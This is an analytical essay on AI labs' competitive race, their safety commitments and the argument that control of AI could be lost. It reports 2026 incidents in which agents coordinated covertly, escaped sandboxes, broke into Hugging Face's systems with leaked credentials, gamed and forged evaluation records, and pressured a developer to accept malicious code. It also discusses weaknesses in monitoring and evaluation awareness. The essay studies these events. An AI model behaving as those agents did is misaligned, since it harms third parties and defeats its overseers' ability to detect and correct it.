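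The second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites in Unexpected Ways*, the company said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

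Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. By then, it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI's executives gave no estimate in August of how long the new procedures would delay the company, 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. The article suggests that the pause in training frontier models could affect OpenAI's competitive pace and its plans to go public.

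The August pause is also evidence that a company can keep a written commitment under pressure. Tests had indicated that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI largely halted development without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

How much restraint this shows depends on what OpenAI expected to lose by carrying on. Even a racing lab will accept a delay that removes enough of the hazard, as in Gan's model. OpenAI may well have thought that keeping its agents from attacking other organisations was worth a few weeks' delay, especially since it would face many of the consequences itself, such as lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers. This is closer to the races that Han and colleagues model, in which the careless developer suffers the harm,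 than to a race in which everyone shares it. But Altman said that no single event had decided the matter, and that researchers had seen various signs of misalignment while capabilities grew faster than they expected. If so, OpenAI was also responding to dangers that had not yet harmed it.

It's also unclear whether competition caused the failures that led to the pauses. Pachocki said that OpenAI had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but did not use them in the test that led to the break-in because it had underestimated the model. A hurried company is probably more likely to make that mistake, but a monopoly could make it too. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI would have closed them sooner with fewer rivals.

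### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could also raise standards, with companies trying to outdo one another on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

Anthropic reviewed the record in February 2026 and found that part of the plan had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's to block requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. OpenAI's framework also shows evidence of imitation, as a footnote acknowledges that the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

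The policy also influenced Anthropic's own conduct. To meet its rules, the company developed better filters for dangerous content and activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. It had expected the security standard alone to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. Afterwards it judged the burden reasonable, which suggests that a lab can take some substantial precautions while competing with others.

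But companies can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI announced a similar one six months later. The timing is consistent with imitation, although both companies may have responded to the same pressure. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports. Carelessness spread in a similar way in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

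In its version of the race to the top, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost than the rival. It doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. The commitment therefore doesn't cover safeguards that take months and hold up a release, which are the ones a race threatens most.

Amodei described his September 2026 plan for pacing as another way to encourage a race to the top, but he committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the company's share prospectus, namely that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

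### Whether safety sells

The race to the top works best if customers reward careful companies. Anthropic's growth is evidence that a company can talk a great deal about risk and still sell to businesses. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. But that growth doesn't show that customers were paying for caution, because Anthropic also sold some of the most capable models available.

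The same quarter offers a rough test of how much buyers care about careful development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and by the end of September it had paused training twice. If buyers cared a lot, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI, but Mowshowitz reports that it lost ground. He attributes this mainly to the practical quality of the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. One quarter is not much evidence, and large customers may take longer than that to change supplier. Still, it suggests that differences in capability can easily outweigh any advantage from a reputation for safety.

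OpenAI's experience also suggests that a short pause hurts a lab less than the labs fear. The company held back its largest training run during the quarter and still gained on a close rival. But any damage would probably show up later, when the delayed models were due.

Anthropic's prospectus emphasizes safety less than Amodei's essays do. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tries to sound as normal as possible, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also reports that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

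A prospectus has to warn investors about what could damage the business, so we should expect some of the emphasis on rivals. Even so, the two documents together are good evidence that competition matters, because the company that most publicly wants to slow AI research by AI has told its investors that it can't do without such research.

### A model that Anthropic held back

Labs sometimes give up sales for safety. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. On 9 June, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

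Anthropic thus went without most of the revenue from its best model for about two months. In return, according to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, and it was striking publicity for the model's abilities. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these influenced the decision.

Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A leader that far ahead can wait two months with little risk that a rival will overtake it, so the case fits the models of competition about as well as it fits the race to the top. A lab that held back its best model while a rival was already selling one just as capable would be much harder to reconcile with the models of competition.

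## How control could be lost, and the evidence so far

A developer with no rivals could test a new system for as long as it liked. According to the argument from loss of control, it might still end up running a system that it could not correct or stop. An older version of the argument, which El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces to Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014, runs from an explosion in machine intelligence to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. A version that fits today's systems needs nothing so sudden. It has four premises:

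1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
3. Human oversight weakens as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them.
4. When AI does AI research, people have less time to notice a failure and repair it.

If all four are true, a developer that keeps building more capable systems will probably eventually build one that pursues the wrong goal and can evade correction, before anyone has fixed the fault.

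### Why training and oversight might fail

Pachocki describes two ways developers now try to instil good values in a model, and a weakness in each. They can score its behaviour against written principles, usually with another AI as the judge, and reward it for complying. This can work very well on average, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. Developers can also steer a model towards the good behaviour in the human writing it learned from. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. Pachocki thinks another company's model probably did this in recent cybersecurity incidents.

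Whatever its task, a system will usually do better with more computing power, information and access, and it can't finish if someone switches it off. So a system that plans well enough has reasons to acquire these things and to avoid being stopped, even if nobody trained it to. The premise about resources therefore does not assume that a system craves power or fears death. These reasons are much weaker for a system that treats being stopped as an acceptable result, which developers can train for.

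To oversee its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In training, OpenAI rewards results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models have no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour.

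People can also weaken oversight by trusting a system that has served them well. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. The paper concludes that as agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never meant to give. One of its examples is from December 2025, when Amazon Web Services gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

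The last premise depends on how far recursive self-improvement goes. Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. People could then have only weeks to find a flaw that would once have taken them a year to find, and a flawed system might be helping to train its successor. But automated research could also speed up work on alignment, and Pachocki wants to use it for that. He notes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with progress in capability, so a developer can't easily pursue one without the other.

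### Which premises need a race

None of the premises mentions a rival, but competition affects some of them more than others.

| Premise | With a single careful developer | What a race adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unreliable | Still holds | Less time to find better methods |
| Many goals favour gaining resources and resisting correction | Still holds | Nothing directly |
| Oversight weakens as systems improve | Still holds, though the developer can afford to watch more closely | Pressure to skip checks and delegate sooner |
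| AI-driven research shortens the time for repairs | Holds only if the developer automates research quickly | A strong reason to automate it quickly |

Replacing a lab's owners or regulators could change how much the lab spends on monitoring, how fast it automates its research and whether it stops when a test goes badly, but it would not make its training methods more reliable. A single project therefore has an advantage only if it uses its freedom from rivals to monitor more, automate more slowly and stop after bad tests. If it automates research as fast as it can, because its leaders are impatient or a foreign state is catching up, all four premises still apply to it.

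By this argument, whoever governs advanced AI must meet two difficult requirements. They must be able to recognise that a system is unsafe, and they must be willing to leave it switched off, perhaps for years.

### From deviation to strict loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* divides loss of control into three degrees of severity. In a deviation, a system does something nobody authorised, but the harm is limited. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, though people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control cannot be contained, and its worst case is human extinction.

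Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and uncontrolled AI, drew up this scale by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence. It used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on axes with arbitrary units, so the borders between degrees are a matter of judgement. The scale is still useful because the evidence differs so much from one degree to the next. The outage at Amazon Web Services was a deviation. Bollinger and colleagues mention a British project that has documented hundreds of cases of deceptive or otherwise concerning behaviour in conversations that users shared online. But when they wrote in June 2026, nobody had confirmed a case of an AI system operating outside human control, which is what they wanted to detect.

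Premises about deviations are therefore based on observation, while claims about strict loss of control are extrapolated from those observations. How justified the extrapolation is depends on whether the small failures have the same causes as the large ones would.

### What tests have found

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI companies' own agents could already escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing.

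METR judged what the agents could have done and didn't observe a rogue deployment. The word "minimal" also limits the finding, because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it running once people look for it. But the finding covered four competing companies, so it is hard to blame on one company's mistakes.

A model may also behave well in such tests because it has recognised that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The share was much higher in the scenarios that matter most here, such as those about resisting shutdown, so good results in those scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem.

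The same doubt applies to bad behaviour, which can look worse than it is. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute watched an Anthropic model submit malicious code to an open-source project. The model then created online profiles and used them to press a human developer to approve the code, but the developer refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the Institute had not told the models it tested to stay off the internet. The Institute's researchers were unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. A model that thinks it is playing a part may be less misaligned than one that knowingly deceives a stranger, although the stranger faces the same malicious code in both cases.

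### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The chronology here follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June. It didn't plan to release them, and it had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another. On 12 May one agent left a note in an internal service that others also used, asking for a missing file. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and some used it to share ways of reaching the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised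 an alert on 27 June.

By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked the service out. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations. The main evaluation contained 898 tasks in which an agent had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By 8 July agents stuck on these tasks had built a new board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

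On 10 July an agent found and shared Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 July they also gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents after a security alert on 19 July, connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and announced its part on 21 July.

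In a separate investigation of the episode, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 agents joined the attack. At its height on 11 July, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part soon after encountering it.

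Wijk and colleagues explain the attack somewhat differently from OpenAI, which stresses that the agents were looking for solutions online. They find that most of the agents already had a way to produce the hidden answers and were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which the agents expected to check for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

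Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and did not verify OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment.

### How well the incident fits the argument

The evidence best fits the premise that training is unreliable. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, had increased over one training run. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased, and OpenAI thinks it grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. Both behaviours were unintended results of the ordinary process of rewarding success.

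The agents also sought resources that their tasks did not require. Some stopped working on their own task and collected access and credentials for the group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that agreed to experiments likely to make their own task fail, because the result would help the others. In this respect, the agents were not much like the self-preserving machine of older arguments. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the researchers studied showed interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries. But in every case the researchers saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer and not people.

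The agents did not all behave alike. Some read the board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. So an individual model's good conduct may not predict what hundreds of copies will do together.

The incident gives mixed support to the premise about oversight. OpenAI missed signs for weeks, but largely because its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a separate experiment, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software controls normally used with ChatGPT, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

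That result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiment itself, on the evaluation it already knew had gone wrong. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a company runs so many agents. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and in July only one agent had to find the credentials.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity that triggers the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It plans to eventually make shutdown automatic in severe cases, because agents work faster than people can respond. The incident is weak evidence about AI-driven research, because OpenAI could stop work and make repairs before it built anything more capable.

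This incident ranked as a deviation in severity. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but people contained it, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Similar failures happened elsewhere that summer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Meta model was told to hack a fictitious company in a test, but a contractor had mistakenly left it with internet access, and it broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Anthropic disclosed three cases involving its own models.

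### The government websites

OpenAI kept reviewing what its agents had done online, and on 25 September it disclosed that some had used US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had reached two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that all the information was public and that OpenAI found no sign that its agents had used SEC credentials or changed anything. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

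Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing the sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of several states, although it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI.

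These events did far less damage than the July attack, and reading public data does not amount to escaping human control. They are more worrying as evidence about oversight. Two months after OpenAI began investigating its agents, outsiders using public web data could still tell the company things about those agents that it had not announced. If a company can't list what its agents have done, it has little reason to be confident that it would notice an agent that was more careful to avoid detection.

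### How likely a catastrophe is

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the estimate that drew the most attention in 2026. Axios reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate therefore does not assume that Anthropic is careless, but it does cover a world in which several companies compete.

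Pachocki judges that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He gives no probability, and because his claim is about present methods, he could also think extinction very unlikely. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that without action a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible". He had in mind agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, which would probably be at least bounded loss of control.

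Other researchers have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one estimate of the risk has dropped from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. One reason for optimism is that language models learn from human writing. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever be made to understand human values, but today's models plainly understand a great deal about them. Understanding may not be enough, since many of the July agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway.

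Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Forecasters have since moved the date much closer, and a few people hold that AGI is already here. The respondents' views on the pace of change after that point remain more useful than their date because they bear directly on how long people would have to repair a failure.

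These numbers summarise how convincing someone finds a series of premises. They aren't frequencies, because nobody has watched many civilisations build superintelligence. The premises can be less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 13%. That person doubts the conclusion but still has good reason to worry about it.

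### The sceptical case

Scepticism about loss of control used to rest largely on the weakness of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a sceptical case that still holds after the advances of 2026. They regard advanced AI as transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they deny that capability alone determines what happens next. They think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects of AI more than progress in capabilities will.

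The strongest version of the objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. A system that can prove a famous conjecture has no control over a hospital or an electricity grid until people connect it, and they usually do that in stages, with chances to find faults and disconnect it. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Faster AI research might therefore produce systems that are superb at mathematics and programming long before one that could outmanoeuvre governments for years. Meanwhile, society would learn from each failure, as it has with other dangerous technologies.

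On this view, alignment is only one defence among many. Institutions already cope with untrustworthy people by limiting their access, auditing their work and preparing to recover from the damage they do. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly leaps far beyond human ability. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

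The Hugging Face incident supports them. The agents were skilled enough to break into two companies, yet they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Ordinary protections would have prevented most of the trouble, and the companies involved recovered within weeks. OpenAI responded by improving its security and alignment training.

But slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't affect them without their permission. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's research model, and caution about new technology would not have kept out agents that came in through security flaws. AI companies are also the organisations least likely to adopt AI slowly, and the argument from loss of control is mostly about what happens inside them. If automated research accelerates rapidly there, a far more capable system could appear while the rest of society is still adopting AI at its usual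 pace.

A related weakness of resilience is that it relies on recovery and learning. This suits deviations and many cases of bounded loss of control, but strict loss of control is by definition unrecoverable. Sceptics can answer that a system would have to pass through many smaller, visible failures before it could do anything irreversible. That seems likely if progress is gradual and people act on what they see. The second condition may not hold, since OpenAI had almost two months of warnings before 19 July and did not connect them.

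oliviahelens concedes that the sceptics are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the more important question is how transformative AI might be at the extreme. This is a fair point about burdens of proof. Someone who wants to show that most industries will change slowly needs evidence about typical cases, while someone who wants to dismiss strict loss of control has to rule out an unusual one.

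The two camps disagree less about what to do than their forecasts suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out where sceptics agree with those who expect superintelligence within a few years, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Both camps accept that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, have independent auditors check developers, and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

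## The argument that a careful developer must get there first

Several people have founded companies to build advanced AI even though they think alignment is unsolved. They reason that someone will build the technology, and that it might be someone careless or hungry for power, so people who understand the danger should get there first. Governments can reason in the same way about rival states.

The argument holds only if other developers would build the technology anyway, and at about the same time. The new developer must also be safer than the ones it hopes to beat, and its entry must not speed up the others by much. If it gains a lead, it must be able and willing to use that lead to do safety work.

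A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an existing developer would run a 40% risk of disaster in building advanced AI. A newcomer would run only a 20% risk, and it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, its entry lowers the overall risk from 40% to about 33%. But if competition raises the existing developer's risk to 50%, the overall risk returns to 40%. If the newcomer also becomes less careful under pressure, its entry makes disaster more likely. This can happen because the newcomer's caution helps only if it finishes first, and otherwise its entry has only made the existing developer more dangerous.

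### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection drawn from court filings and OpenAI's own posts.

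Google owned DeepMind, the lab OpenAI's founders most feared. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He raised the same concern ten years later, when he testified in his lawsuit over OpenAI's founding purpose. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he said that Google had had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with "no counterbalance".

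OpenAI's founders made two separate arguments, that it would be a safer builder and that it would keep Google from having sole control. Greg Brockman, another founder, argued in March 2016 that many AI agents with similar abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. To act as a counterweight, OpenAI would only need to be about as capable as Google, not safer. But the two aims conflict, because a careful developer needs a large lead to slow down without being overtaken, and a counterweight prevents anyone from having one. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the danger arises when two teams are closely matched.

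Altman's claim that AI would happen anyway was mostly a claim about Google. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, but few of them could have paid for the necessary hardware. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, estimated in 2017 that the hardware might cost up to $10 billion. Altman's claim is much stronger now that half a dozen companies in two countries are spending more than that. Some of those companies exist because their founders believed AI would happen anyway, and each new lab has made that belief more accurate.

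OpenAI's entry also put pressure on DeepMind before OpenAI had anything to sell. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone there. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

OpenAI's founders had planned to publish their research. In January 2016 an outsider, whose name is redacted in the court files, warned Musk that this could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI kept publishing but could not seriously compete with Google, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale.

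### Who would control OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) published its own timeline and a selection of emails during its legal fight with Musk. OpenAI had an interest in looking good, but the most important email is also in the court record. By early 2017 the founders had realised that AGI would need billions of dollars of computing power, and that summer they and Musk agreed to move to a for-profit structure. In the autumn Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. He said the control would be temporary and that he expected a board of perhaps sixteen people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

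On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk, objecting that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but they feared he would change his mind once the company made real progress. Musk had also argued that their freedom to leave would restrain him. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would be much more important than anyone who resigned from it. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", such as the one he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create, so it made no sense to adopt a structure that made one possible.

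They also had doubts about Altman, because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They admitted that they had not pushed harder on control because they were thinking about their own financial returns. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later.

This exchange is a problem for anyone who claims to be the safer developer. The founders started their lab to prevent one man's dictatorship, and within two years they thought they had nearly set up another. Everyone in the dispute cared about the dangers of AI, but they could not settle how to keep a well-meaning founder to his intentions after he had gained power. One reader commenting on the archive also points out that Hassabis seems to hold ordinary humanist values, so fear of him in particular is a strange reason to start a rival lab. Ambitious people who want to build the technology themselves will tend to find fault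 with whoever is ahead.

Musk made his second attempt in early 2018. On 31 January he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Musk agreed that nothing else had any hope of matching Google, but he thought that even with Tesla the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

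A founder who relies on this argument has to predict both who would otherwise win and how hard safety will be. OpenAI's founders were unusually well informed, but in 2018 they got both wrong. In December of that year, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI did then raise far more money, but four years later it released ChatGPT and set off the current AI boom. Brockman had written in January 2018 that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than eight years later, Pachocki judges that no lab has done so.

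In the same email Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should refuse to destroy the world in a close race. A draft announcement from 2019 included a promise that OpenAI would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even for no payout, to avoid such a race, but the number of rivals grew.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Former OpenAI executives, among them Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a mission centred on safety. In effect, they applied to OpenAI the argument that OpenAI's founders had applied to Google. Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, according to Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he had become a staunch proponent of winning that race. His call for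 a slower pace in September 2026 was at least his second change of emphasis. People can change their minds for good reasons, but to accept the argument for a careful developer, the public must trust that developer's judgement over many years.

Anthropic has the best claim to have met the safety condition. Other companies copied its safety framework and some of its safeguards, and it held back Claude Mythos for two months. But its entry also added another strong competitor. In Gan's model, a third racing lab makes a catastrophe much more likely, so a careful newcomer might have to do a great deal of good to offset the harm of joining the race.

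There is some direct evidence that the field as a whole sped up. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether speed is dangerous. Brundage's chapter compares how long companies tested their models. In 2023, companies sometimes kept a finished model for many months, but by 2025 external testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage attributes part of the change to more mature testing and part to tighter competition. Nobody can say how much of that competition was due to Anthropic, since Google, Meta and the Chinese labs were also pushing ahead.

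Musk started xAI, now SpaceXAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It's hard to see how his company could have met the condition about not speeding up other developers, because it entered a race that he had just said was too fast. When a lawyer asked Musk in April 2026 whether xAI, which opposed OpenAI, had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". If newcomers can do this, a careful leader's progress helps less careful rivals catch up.

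Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. With nothing to sell in the meantime, it faces less pressure from customers and release dates. In that respect, its design does more to meet the condition about speeding up the rest than the others' designs did. But it still competes for researchers and money, and outsiders have no product to test, so they must take its word that safety is ahead.

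Each of these departures probably also made the older lab less careful, because some of the people most worried about safety left it. Perhaps they could have achieved little by staying. Still, a founder should compare the new lab with the old one as it would be if the founder had stayed and argued.

### Turning a lead into safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the leading developer could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by doing extra alignment work while AI is improving itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model of Joe Carlsmith's that compares the most capable system a developer could handle safely with the most capable system it has built. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. When tests show that the second is about to overtake the first,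 the developer has to stop, and knowing about the danger is of little use if it can't.

A race weakens this ability. An organisation that has hired, raised money and set deadlines to be first will find it hard to change its habits when it is winning. In 2023, for example, when ChatGPT had given OpenAI a clear commercial lead, the company promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team, co-led by Sutskever, that worked on the alignment of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI did not keep this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is more encouraging. The company had a lead of about seven months in one dangerous capability and spent two of those months letting others repair their software.

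Both cases involved short periods and limited costs. A seven-month lead allows at most seven months of extra work, and the leader will want to keep some of that time in reserve. If alignment takes years, no lab has yet had a long enough lead.

### The same argument between states

The argument was extended from companies to countries early on. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project, with two question marks for the project's date. Musk's comment implies an objection to the plan that he didn't raise. If China will obtain whatever an American lab develops, then developing it faster also gets it to China sooner.

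Bessent's position in September 2026, that the United States cannot pause because China will not, is the same argument without a promise about safety. It relies heavily on the claim that others will build the technology anyway. Beyond that, its supporters usually mean that America would use advanced AI better, which is different from being less likely to lose control of it. A democracy might use a controllable superintelligence far better than an authoritarian state would, but it makes no difference which country builds it if nobody can control it.

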